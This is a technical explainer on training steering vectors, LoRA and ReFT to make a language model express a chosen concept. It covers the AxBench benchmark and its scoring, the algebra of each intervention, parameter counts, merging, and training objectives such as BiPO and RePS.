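# Training steering vectors, LoRA and ReFT to make a language model express a concept

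## Hidden activations, concepts and how steering is scored

Steering controls what a language model writes by changing the numbers it computes while it runs, or a very small part of the weights used to compute them. A developer picks a concept, which in this field means any topic, style or rule that a short phrase can describe, such as gambling, the Golden Gate Bridge or answering only in Spanish. The developer then trains a small change, called an intervention, that brings the concept into the model's answers whatever the question and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

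The three main kinds of method differ in what they change and how. A steering vector is a single list of numbers that the model adds to its internal state for every input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. Representation finetuning (ReFT) trains a function that edits the internal state.

The usual alternatives are to ask for the concept in the prompt or to retrain the whole model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies steering as a third kind of adaptation. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the hidden activations. LoRA counts as fine-tuning in this scheme, but work on concepts treats it together with steering vectors because researchers train both on the same examples and test them the same way. Steering vectors, LoRA and ReFT are all easy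 to undo, since removing the trained parameters restores the original model.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text. It then passes these vectors through the layers, each of which updates every token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden activation. Its length, usually written *d*, is the same at every layer. It is 768 in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in GPT-2-XL and 12,288 in GPT-3.

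Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the activation. Each computes an update and adds it to what was there before, so that, if *h*⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's activation after layer *l* and *u*⁽ˡ⁾ is the sum of that layer's updates,

*h*⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *u*⁽ˡ⁾.

This running total, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

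Steering is practical because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A vector added to the stream at layer 10 stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so all later layers work from the altered activation. Through attention, later tokens also draw on the altered activations of earlier ones, so one edit at one layer can affect a whole answer.

Activations change with every input, while the weights, which are the numbers in the matrices that compute the updates, stay the same. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on an example, then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce that error. Frozen weights are left out of this adjustment. When a developer trains an intervention, all the original weights are frozen. The error signal still passes back through the frozen layers, but it changes only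 the few numbers that belong to the intervention. A steering vector in GPT-2-XL, for example, adds 1,600 trained numbers to a model with 1.5 billion frozen ones.

### Rank

Small interventions are small because they can push activations in only a few independent directions. The number of these directions is the intervention's rank. If each activation had only three numbers, it would be a point in ordinary space. A rank-1 intervention could move that point along a line, a rank-2 intervention across a plane, and a rank-3 intervention anywhere. A steering vector has rank 1, as does any other intervention that pushes activations along a single line, even if it pushes harder on some inputs than on others.

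For a weight matrix, low rank also saves much storage. A full 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million numbers. A rank-1 matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it can be stored as 24,576 numbers, and a rank-4 matrix still takes fewer than 100,000. The residual stream is a running sum and has no weights. *ReFT* (2024) points out that LoRA therefore cannot act on the stream directly. LoRA has to attach to a matrix that feeds the stream, such as the last one in the attention part of a layer.

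### The linear representation hypothesis

Training a single direction to represent gambling makes most sense if the model already has something like a gambling direction. The assumption that models have such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If so, how far an activation lies along the gambling direction shows how much gambling is in the text, and pushing the activation further in that direction should make the model write more about gambling.

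The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between the word vectors their models had learned followed rough patterns. For example, "king" minus "queen" roughly equaled "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector seemed to turn a male word into its female counterpart. How well this worked depended on the test. Lee and colleagues recount that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

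The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some features that way. The strong form is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single line cannot represent. Almost nothing could refute the weak form, and success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another concept or model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family".

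The version most relevant to steering comes from Park and colleagues (2024). It separates three claims about a concept defined by pairs of opposites, such as male and female words: the differences between the two members of each pair all lie in one shared subspace; a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads off a position along one direction) can measure the concept; and adding a steering vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three claims are linked under a suitable way of measuring angles and lengths. But the proof covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and most steering is applied at earlier layers. In those layers, experiments are needed to determine whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best produces it.

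The choice of concept matters as much as the choice of layer. Nanda and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a small transformer that had learned Othello from game records. Probes trained to classify pieces as black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but accuracy rose to 99% when the same kind of probe classified them as "my" pieces or "your" pieces. The activations encoded the board in both cases, but the black and white labels did not match how the model represented it. A concept phrased in English may have the same problem, so a weak steering vector could reflect the phrasing as much as the method.

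Ostermann and colleagues think steering requires less than either form of the hypothesis claims. In their view, it needs only approximate linear structure that is common and stable enough for adding a vector to the activations to have predictable effects. This is a reasonable working assumption, and experiments with trained interventions are one way to test it.

LoRA developed largely separately from this work, as a way to save memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to adapt GPT-3 to many tasks without storing a separate copy of its 175 billion weights for each, and guessed that the change a task requires has low rank. Steering vectors came from research into how much a frozen model can already do. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to find a separate vector for each sentence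 that made GPT-2 reproduce it when added to the activations. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector without training. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed another prompt. They called the method activation addition, and a vector computed from recorded activations in this way, without gradient training, is an extracted vector. *ReFT* combined the two approaches in 2024. It kept LoRA's low rank and gradient training but trained a change to the activations instead of the weights, in a form based on interpretability experiments that replace a slice of one activation with the matching slice of another.

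### The AxBench task

By early 2025 there were many ways to steer a model but no common test that compared them with prompting and fine-tuning. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provided one, and most of the evidence on trained steering now comes from it or a benchmark derived from it. The same group had earlier introduced ReFT, one of the methods the benchmark tests.

AxBench starts from a list of concepts in plain words, taken from work on sparse autoencoders. These are networks that learn without labels to split activations into many candidate concept directions. GemmaScope is a public collection of these autoencoders for Google's open Gemma-2 models, and the website Neuronpedia gives a short description of each direction, usually written by a language model. Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions each for layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and layers 20 and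 31 of the 9-billion-parameter one. Some concepts are oddly specific, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "layout attributes in a UI design context".

Each concept then gets 144 labelled training examples, half with the concept and half without. For the first half, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini classifies the concept as text, code or maths, and the pipeline draws 72 instructions of that type from existing collections (school word problems, in the case of maths). The same model then writes an answer to each instruction that includes the concept. It is told to avoid copying words from the concept's description where possible, and to include the concept even if the answer stops making full sense. For the other 72 examples, the Gemma model under study writes ordinary answers to a separate set of instructions, with no mention of any concept. All the concepts share these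 72 examples. The training data costs less than a cent per concept.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the training data, in which one instruction has two answers. The instruction asks for some of the minor houses in the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is "terms related to online gambling and casinos". The answer with the concept opens in a land "where fortunes can flip faster than a deck of cards", then compares House Martell to a slot machine with unexpected payouts and House Tyrell to chips on a roulette table. The answer without the concept just lists houses, such as House Martell of Dorne and House Tully of Riverrun. The first answer comes from AxBench, which had only one answer per question. Wu, Yu and colleagues added the second because their training method compares two answers to the same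 question.

AxBench uses its concepts for two tests. In concept detection, a method uses the activations to predict whether a text contains the concept. Some texts are deliberately hard because they use a related word in an unrelated sense. For gambling, this could be a passage about computer chips. The score is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

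To test steering, Wu, Arora and colleagues took 10 instructions for each concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday requests not used in training. The model answers each one in at most 128 tokens with the intervention switched on. For example, a vector that has learned to bring gambling into a list of noble houses must now bring it into an explanation of natural selection. The test instructions differ more from the training ones for code and maths concepts, whose training instructions came from programming tasks and word problems.

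### The steering score

A language model, again gpt-4o-mini, judges every answer. It gives three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, each in a separate query, and must write a short explanation before each rating.

- The concept score is 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears only slightly or awkwardly, and 2 if it fits in well.
- The instruction score measures whether the answer is on the topic of the request.
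- The fluency score measures whether the text reads naturally, with 0 for gibberish or endless repetition.

Wu and colleagues first used a single query to score everything, but the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They scored fluency separately because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments that touched on both the concept and the request.

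Despite its name, the instruction score measures only whether an answer is on topic. The judge is told to ignore how informative the answer is. In the Westeros example, the plain list begins with Martell, Tully, Greyjoy, Arryn and Tyrell. These are among the great houses of the series, so they are wrong answers to a question about minor houses, but the list could still earn a 2.

The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For ratings *c*, *i* and *f*, none of them zero, it is

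score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

and if any rating is zero the score is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. An answer with 2, 0 and 2 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This is deliberate. A model that ignores the question and rambles fluently about casinos has failed at the task, and so has one that answers perfectly without a word about gambling. It also makes the scale lumpy: a single answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method that averages 0.75 might be mediocre throughout, or it might produce good answers half the time and complete failures the other half.

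What remains is how hard to push. Most interventions have a steering factor, a number that multiplies their effect, and the right value varies from concept to concept. Wu and colleagues give an example with the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and a request to explain natural selection, using a rank-1 variant of ReFT. With a factor of 0.2 the model compares evolution to children in a playground, and the judge finds no trace of the concept, so the score is 0. At 1.0 it describes birds in a sunset meadow, with ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2. At 1.2 evolution has vanished and the text is all picnics and laughter. (The ratings printed beside this last answer repeat those of the first and look like a copying slip.)

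AxBench therefore tries 14 factors for each concept. It splits the 10 instructions into two groups of five, picks the factor with the best average score on the first group, and reports that factor's score on the second. Because the model samples its words at random, the highest of 14 averages over five answers is likely to be high partly by chance. Reporting that average would overstate the performance of every method with a factor to tune, especially those with the noisiest scores. Scoring the chosen factor on new instructions avoids this bias. Five answers are still a small basis for the choice, and a factor that won by chance will tend to do worse on the second group, which lowers the reported score. Averaging over 500 concepts per layer removes much of the remaining noise.

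Wu, Yu and colleagues kept these rules for the newer, larger Gemma-3 models, but they used 100 concepts, drew all the training instructions from the general text pool, and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens. In their trials, longer answers tended to raise the scores of prompted models, so Gemma-3 and Gemma-2 scores are not directly comparable.

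## What a steering vector, a LoRA and a ReFT each change

Steering vectors, LoRA and ReFT all change the activations passed to later layers. A steering vector adds a fixed amount, LoRA adds an amount that depends on the input, and LoReFT, the main form of ReFT, overwrites part of the activation. These edits can give identical results on a single example, so telling them apart requires varying the input.

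### Adding a fixed vector

If *h* is a token's activation at the chosen layer, steering with a vector means that the model continues with

*h* + α*v*

in its place. The steering vector *v* has the same length as *h*, and α is the steering factor. The added part α*v* does not depend on *h*, so a token in a love poem and a token in a tax form get exactly the same push. The effect on the output can still differ between them, because the later layers are not linear. Only the product α*v* matters to the model, so doubling α and halving *v* changes nothing.

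The simplest extracted vector, which needs no training, is the difference in means. The developer runs the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, averages the activations of each set at one layer, and subtracts:

*v* = (mean *h* with the concept) − (mean *h* without it).

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as being English answers to questions. If activations had only three numbers and the two averages were (2, 3, 1) and (2, 0, 1), the difference would be (0, 3, 0). Wu, Arora and colleagues, in AxBench, average over every token of the training examples and then rescale the difference to length 1, here (0, 1, 0), so that α alone sets the strength. Turner and colleagues use the same idea with one text on each side, subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". EasySteer, an open-source steering library by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), includes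 the difference of averages under the name contrastive activation addition.

A difference in means includes everything that separates the two sets on average, whether or not it relates to the concept. In AxBench the two sets of answers come from different models, so part of the vector may reflect the difference between their styles. A vector trained on the same answers that contain the concept could pick up that style too. But training adjusts the vector according to its effect on the steered model's predictions, which the difference in means does not use.

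### Adding an amount that depends on the input

LoRA attaches to a weight matrix. If the frozen matrix *W*₀ turns an input *x* into *W*₀*x*, the version with LoRA computes

*W*₀*x* + α*BAx*.

Papers that write vectors as rows reverse the order, giving *xW*₀ + α*xAB*. Either way, *A* reduces *x* to *r* numbers, where *r* is the rank, and *B* expands them into a full-length output. Hu and colleagues start training with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so *BA* is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original until the first update.

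The symbol α has two meanings in work on LoRA. Hu and colleagues multiply *BAx* by α/*r*, where α is a constant they set before training. They divide by *r* so that they don't have to retune other settings when they change the rank. The formula above follows Wu, Yu and colleagues, who use α for the steering factor. Its default value is 1, and a developer can raise or lower it after training, as with a steering vector.

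At rank 1, *A* is a single row *a* and *B* a single column *c*. Multiplying *a* by *x* gives one number, the dot product *a*·*x*, so LoRA adds

α(*a*·*x*)*c*.

A rank-1 LoRA adds a steering vector *c* with a weight, *a*·*x*, that depends on the input *x*. The weight is large when *x* points along *a*, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when *x* points the other way. A LoRA of rank *r* adds up *r* such vectors, each with its own weight. It could push the model towards gambling in a passage about risk and do nothing in a passage about plumbing. A LoRA has no constant term, so to imitate a fixed vector it needs an *a* for which *a*·*x* is nearly the same on every token. Researchers can measure how close a trained LoRA comes to that.

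LoRA is most directly comparable to a steering vector when the matrix it adapts feeds the residual stream, as the last matrix of the attention part or of the feed-forward network does. LoRA can also attach to the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. There, *c* is not a direction in the stream, and the adapter affects the stream only indirectly, by changing these attention weights. Hu and colleagues trained only attention matrices and left the feed-forward networks frozen.

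### Replacing part of the activation

LoReFT edits the activation directly, as a steering vector does, but it first measures what is already there:

*h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*).

The matrix *R* has *r* rows, each a direction of length 1, perpendicular to the others. *Rh* gives the activation's current position along each of these directions. *Wh* + *b* gives *r* new positions, computed from the same activation using a small trained matrix *W* (unrelated to the frozen *W*₀) and *r* trained constants *b*. The bracketed term is the new positions minus the current ones, and *R*ᵀ converts this difference into a full-length vector to add to *h*.

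The old values cancel exactly. Because the rows of *R* are perpendicular and of length 1, *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Measuring the edited activation along the same directions therefore gives

*Rh* + (*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*) = *Wh* + *b*.

Along every direction perpendicular to the rows of *R*, the activation keeps its original value.

*ReFT* adapts this formula from the distributed interchange intervention, which tests whether a set of directions encodes a concept. The experimenter runs a model on two texts, giving a base activation *h* and a source activation *s*, then replaces *h* with *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rh*) and continues the base run. If the directions in *R* encode whether a character is male or female, for example, the swap should change "he" to "she" without changing the rest of the sentence. LoReFT replaces *Rs* with *Wh* + *b*, so training has to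 find the values that a suitable source text would supply.

*ReFT* also describes a simpler variant, DiReFT, which drops the subtraction and no longer requires perpendicular directions:

*h* + *W*₂ᵀ(*W*₁*h* + *b*).

DiReFT keeps the old value and adds the new one to it. It trains faster than LoReFT but did slightly worse in *ReFT*'s commonsense reasoning tests. *ReFT* likens DiReFT to LoRA applied directly to hidden activations. This is nearly right, but multiplying out the brackets also gives a constant term, *W*₂ᵀ*b*, which LoRA does not have and which is an ordinary steering vector.

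Both ReFT variants usually act on only a few tokens of the prompt, while a steering vector usually acts on every token, including those the model generates. The equations do not require this difference. *ReFT* defines an intervention as a function, a layer and a set of positions, and a developer could apply any of these functions at any set of positions.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have three numbers, and the second number measures how much gambling is in the text. Each method gets the simplest possible settings:

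- The steering vector is (0, 1, 0) with α = 3.
- The LoRA has rank 1 and α = 1. It reads the first number and writes to the second, so *a* = (1, 0, 0) and *c* = (0, 1, 0). To keep the example small, its input *x* is the activation itself and its output goes straight into the stream.
- The LoReFT has rank 1, with *R* = (0, 1, 0), *W* = (0, 0, 0) and *b* = 3.

| Original activation | Steering vector | LoRA | LoReFT |
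|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |
| (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 3, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 3, 1) |
| (2, 5, 1) | (2, 8, 1) | (2, 7, 1) | (2, 3, 1) |

The steering vector and the LoReFT give the same result in the first two rows. They differ in the last row, where the token already has a high gambling value. The vector adds 3 more, while the LoReFT lowers the value to 3. The LoRA adds 2 wherever the first number is 2. In the middle row the first number is −1, so the LoRA subtracts 1 and pushes the text away from gambling.

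This LoReFT's target is always the same because its *W* is zero. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, call this kind of edit a clamping intervention and build it from a single vector. With *W* = (1, 0, 0), the target would be the first number of *h* plus 3, which is 5 in the first row and 2 in the second. If training made *W* equal to *R*, *Wh* and *Rh* would cancel and leave *h* + *R*ᵀ*b*, which is *h* plus a steering vector. LoReFT can therefore do anything a steering vector can, but it has more numbers to train.

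The steering factor also works differently for LoReFT. Wu, Yu and colleagues multiply the whole edit by α, so the new value along each direction is (1 − α) times the old value plus α times the target. The activation moves halfway to the target at α = 0.5, reaches it at α = 1 and passes it above 1. With α = 2, the gambling value in the first row of the table becomes 6, but the value in the last row falls from 5 to 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, because raising the factor lowers any value that started above the target.

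### One formula for all the forms

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering vectors, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning into one formula. Most steps inside a transformer layer multiply an activation by a matrix and may then add a constant vector, called a bias. Mathematicians call this an affine map. An intervention changes the matrix, the bias or both:

(*W*₀ + *m*₁Δ*W*)*h* + (*b*₀ + *m*₂Δ*b*).

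*W*₀ and *b*₀ are the model's frozen matrix and bias, Δ*W* and Δ*b* are the trained changes, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are steering factors. The output differs from the original model's by *m*₁Δ*Wh* + *m*₂Δ*b*, where only the first term varies with the input.

Xu, Wu and colleagues do not include ReFT, but it fits if we replace *W*₀ with the identity matrix, since the residual stream passes activations along unchanged. Multiplying out the two ReFT equations gives the last two rows of this table.

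| Form | Δ*W* | Δ*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | none | *v* |
| LoRA | *BA* | none |
| Fine-tuning one matrix and its bias | any matrix | any vector |
| DiReFT | *W*₂ᵀ*W*₁ | *W*₂ᵀ*b* |
| LoReFT | *R*ᵀ(*W* − *R*) | *R*ᵀ*b* |

In the worked example, LoReFT's Δ*W* erases the second number and its Δ*b* puts a 3 in its place. The edit is affine for any one token, although Wu, Yu and colleagues describe LoReFT as capable of non-linear interventions.

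ReFT-r1, the rank-1 variant of ReFT that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with AxBench, does not fit the formula during training, because each token's edit depends on all the other tokens. It has one trained direction *w*, which it uses both to read *h* and to edit it. It computes *h*·*w* for every token in the text, sets negative results to zero, averages the *k* largest results, and adds that average times *w* to every token's *h*. After training, Wu, Arora and colleagues add α*w* instead, so at test time ReFT-r1 is a steering vector.

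### Why a steering vector is not just a trained bias

In the shared formula, a steering vector looks like a change to a bias, and training biases is an established method. BitFit, which Ben Zaken and colleagues published in 2022, fine-tunes a model's bias vectors and freezes everything else. But a bias is usually inside a layer, while a steering vector acts on the residual stream after the layer has added its output. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this difference in position affects training.

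In their simplified layer, the model computes *y* = *W*₀*h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *b*₀ and then adds some function *f* of the result to the stream:

*h*⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *f*(*y*).

Let *g* be the gradient at *h*⁽ˡ⁾, which lists how much a slight increase in each number of the activation would change the training error. A steering vector added at that point has the gradient α*g*, so training can move it in exactly the direction that reduces the error fastest. The gradient for the bias is *J*ᵀ*g*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*. The error signal has to pass back through *f* first, which generally changes its direction. (The appendix prints an additional factor of *W*₀ᵀ in the bias gradient. It should not be there, because the bias enters after the multiplication by *W*₀, but the conclusion holds without it.)

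How much this matters depends on what lies between the bias and the stream. In GPT-2, nothing lies between the last bias of a feed-forward network and the stream, so *f*(*y*) = *y* and training that bias is the same as training a steering vector at the end of the layer. By contrast, the Gemma-2 models used in AxBench normalise the output of each attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, according to their technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). The normalisation divides the output by its root mean square, a measure of its typical size, and then applies learned gains.

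For example, if we ignore the gains, a block output of (2, 0, 1) normalises to about (1.55, 0, 0.77). Adding a bias of (0, 3, 0) changes the output to (2, 3, 1), which normalises to about (0.93, 1.39, 0.46). The second number rises by 1.39 instead of 3, and the other two shrink. Even a bias of (0, 300, 0) would raise the second number only to about 1.73, and it would shrink the other two almost to zero. A steering vector added to the stream has no such limit and doesn't change the other numbers.

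### How many numbers each form trains

The smallest Gemma-2 model has 26 layers, a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide and about 2.6 billion parameters. A steering vector for it has 2,304 trained numbers, about one for every 1.1 million parameters in the frozen model. Bao and colleagues also train the steering factor, which adds one more number.

ReFT needs *r* directions to read from, *r* directions to write to and *r* constants. LoRA's parameter count depends on the matrix it changes, because *A* must match the size of the matrix's input and *B* the size of its output. In this model, the last attention matrix takes in 2,048 numbers and the last feed-forward matrix takes in 9,216. Both output 2,304. (*Gemma 2* lists the feed-forward width as 18,432, which counts two parallel branches that the model multiplies together.)

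| Intervention at one layer of Gemma-2-2B | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on the last attention matrix | 2,048 + 2,304 | 4,352 |
| Rank-1 LoReFT or DiReFT | 2 × 2,304 + 1 | 4,609 |
| Rank-4 LoRA on the last attention matrix | 4 × (2,048 + 2,304) | 17,408 |
| Rank-4 LoReFT or DiReFT | 2 × 4 × 2,304 + 4 | 18,436 |
| Rank-4 LoRA on the last feed-forward matrix | 4 × (9,216 + 2,304) | 46,080 |
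| Retraining the last feed-forward matrix | 9,216 × 2,304 | 21,233,664 |

Wu, Yu and colleagues use rank 4 at four layers of this model, which gives LoReFT 73,744 trained numbers. They apply the same edit to the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. A separate edit for each of the ten positions would require 737,440.

*ReFT* reports that LoReFT uses 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. This saving must come from using lower ranks or editing fewer places, because the table shows that a LoReFT and a LoRA of equal rank at comparable places are almost the same size.

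### Which forms can be merged into the weights

A developer can fold a trained LoRA into the model by replacing *W*₀ with *W*₀ + α*BA*. The model then runs as fast as the original, and subtracting α*BA* restores it. But a merged model expresses the same concept for every user. To express gambling for one request and the Golden Gate Bridge for another in the same batch, a server has to keep the adapters separate and do the extra multiplication each time. Separate adapters still save storage. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 take about 354 gigabytes as one shared model plus 100 small adapters, compared with 35 terabytes as full copies.

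A steering vector can be merged only if it applies to every token and the model has a bias that feeds directly into the stream. GPT-2 has suitable biases, but Gemma-2-2B has none, since its matrices and normalisation gains account for all 2,024,517,888 parameters that *Gemma 2* reports outside the token embeddings. Without such a bias, software has to add the vector while the model runs. EasySteer, for example, wraps each layer when it loads the model, then edits the layer's output activations before they reach the next layer.

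ReFT cannot be merged in this way for any of these models, because it edits the residual stream itself, which no single matrix produces. It also edits only chosen positions in the prompt, whereas merged weights would apply to every token. The number of edited positions is fixed, so the extra computation does not grow with the length of the prompt.

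## Training objectives

A training objective is a formula that turns the model's predictions on the training examples into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters that the form of intervention makes trainable. Work on steering mainly uses two kinds of objective. A language-modelling objective raises the probability of example answers that contain the concept, while a preference objective raises the probability of one answer relative to another.

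This section uses one invented example to illustrate most of the formulas. Let *x* be an instruction, *y* a plain answer and *y*ᶜ an answer that includes the concept. Both answers are 100 tokens long. The original model gives *y* a log-probability of −60 and *y*ᶜ a log-probability of −240. These are natural logarithms, and values closer to zero mean more probable answers. The averages per token are −0.6 and −2.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 9%. The plain answer is normally more probable, because a model rarely mentions an unrelated concept such as roulette when answering a question about noble houses.

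### Language modelling

Write *p* for probabilities under the original model and *p*′ for probabilities with the intervention switched on. The language-modelling loss is

loss = −log *p*′(*y*ᶜ | *x*) = −Σ log *p*′(*y*ᶜₜ | *x*, *y*ᶜ₁ … *y*ᶜₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. At each position the model sees the example answer up to that point, whatever it would have written itself. This practice, called teacher forcing, lets the model score all 100 tokens in one pass. The tokens of the instruction do not count towards the loss. In the example the loss starts at 240. If training brings it down to 100, the typical token probability has risen from 9% to 37%.

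Wu, Arora and colleagues discard the plain answers when they train LoRA and LoReFT for AxBench, so nothing in the loss separates the concept from the style of the model that wrote the answers.

Steering vectors trained this way ranked last of twelve methods in AxBench, with steering scores of 0.072 and 0.001 at the two layers of Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 and 0.008 at the two layers of the 9B model. LoReFT, trained with the same objective, ranked second, behind prompting, so the objective was very unlikely to be the cause of the low scores. Wu, Yu and colleagues later kept the objective but varied the steering factor at random during training and retuned the other settings. The vectors then scored 0.663 at layer 10 of the 2B model and 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model.

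### ReFT-r1's joint objective

ReFT-r1 uses its single direction *w* both to read activations and to edit them, so its loss trains *w* to detect a concept as well as to produce it. The detection score of token *i* is

*a*ᵢ = max(0, *h*ᵢ·*w*),

where the function that replaces negative numbers with zero is known as ReLU. The average of the *k* highest scores sets how strongly the edit pushes along *w*. If five tokens score 0, 4, 0.5, 2 and 0, and *k* is 2, the average is 3 and every activation gains 3*w*. The loss is

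loss = −log *p*′(*y*ᶜ | *x*) + λ Σ *a*ᵢ,

where this sum covers only the tokens outside the top *k*. In the example it adds 0.5λ. The added term is an L1 penalty, meaning a penalty on the sum of absolute values, and the constant λ sets its weight. It pushes all but the *k* highest scores towards zero, so that *w* responds strongly to a few tokens instead of weakly to everything.

The language-modelling term also trains the detector, because *w* appears twice in the edit. The edit makes an answer more probable only if *w* responds to the gambling words in it and pushes the activations in a helpful direction. If *w* does not respond to those words, the average is close to zero and the edit has almost no effect. Wu, Arora and colleagues fix the length of *w* at 1, so the strength of the push during training comes from the scores.

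In AxBench, ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543 for steering, while vectors trained with language modelling alone averaged 0.026. This gap is more likely to come from how strength was set during training than from ReFT-r1 learning to detect the concept. ReFT-r1's strength varied from text to text, while the plain vectors always had a factor of 1. In later results from Wu, Yu and colleagues, vectors trained with language modelling and no detection term beat ReFT-r1 at all four layers, by between 0.030 and 0.179.

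### BiPO and the pull of the original model

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was motivated by a failure of steering vectors extracted from a model's activations. These vectors were usually computed by appending "A" or "B" to multiple-choice questions and averaging the difference between the activations at the two letters. One question, meant to bring out a wealth-seeking persona, described buried gold that the user could secretly keep (A) or report to the authorities (B). Even with "A" appended and the wealth-seeking vector applied, Llama-2-7b-chat went on to advise against keeping the gold, so the activation at the letter did not represent what the model would write next.

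Their alternative, Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), trains the vector on the probabilities of whole answers. It adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for fine-tuning chat models on pairs of better and worse answers. Each training example has a target answer and an opposite one. With *y*ᶜ as the target and *y* as the opposite, BiPO computes how much the vector has changed the log-probability of each and takes the difference:

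Δ = [log *p*′(*y*ᶜ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*ᶜ | *x*)] − [log *p*′(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*)].

The loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the steered model moves from the original, and Wu, Yu and colleagues set it to 0.1. DPO needs a second, frozen copy of the model as a reference, whereas BiPO recovers the original model by switching the vector off.

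BiPO is "bi-directional" because it trains the vector in both directions. At each training step it draws *d* = 1 or *d* = −1 with equal probability, adds *dv* to the activations, and uses −log σ(*d*βΔ) as the loss. When *d* is −1, the vector is reversed and the two answers swap roles. Training therefore makes the same vector produce the target behaviour when added and the opposite behaviour when subtracted. Cao and colleagues used BiPO for traits with two recognisable extremes, such as a persona that seeks or avoids power, and for truthfulness, hallucination and resistance to jailbreaks.

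Gambling has no such opposite, and the other answer in AxBench is an ordinary one that the model would have written anyway. Wu, Yu and colleagues also object that BiPO ties the steered model to its reference, the original model, which assigns very low probability to most concept answers. They therefore expected BiPO to fail at drastic changes, such as making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to programming questions.

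In the example, the vector is zero before training, so Δ is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the concept answer from −240 to −205 and lowers that of the plain answer from −60 to −75. Now Δ = 35 + 15 = 50, βΔ = 5, and the loss is 0.007, so further training can barely reduce it. But the plain answer is still *e*¹³⁰ times as probable as the one about gambling under the steered model. BiPO's loss measures improvement over the original model, so it can be close to zero even if the steered model never expresses the concept in what it writes.

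This matters less when the original model finds both answers plausible, and BiPO is still used in such cases. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes BiPO vectors trained on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding answers for Meta's Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

### RePS, step by step

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) trains on paired answers, as BiPO does, but without the comparison with the original model. Wu, Yu and colleagues train on 72 pairs per concept. A pair isolates the concept better than a single answer does if the two answers differ in little else. In the version that Bao and colleagues use, gpt-4o-mini wrote both answers, so its style appears in both and largely cancels out.

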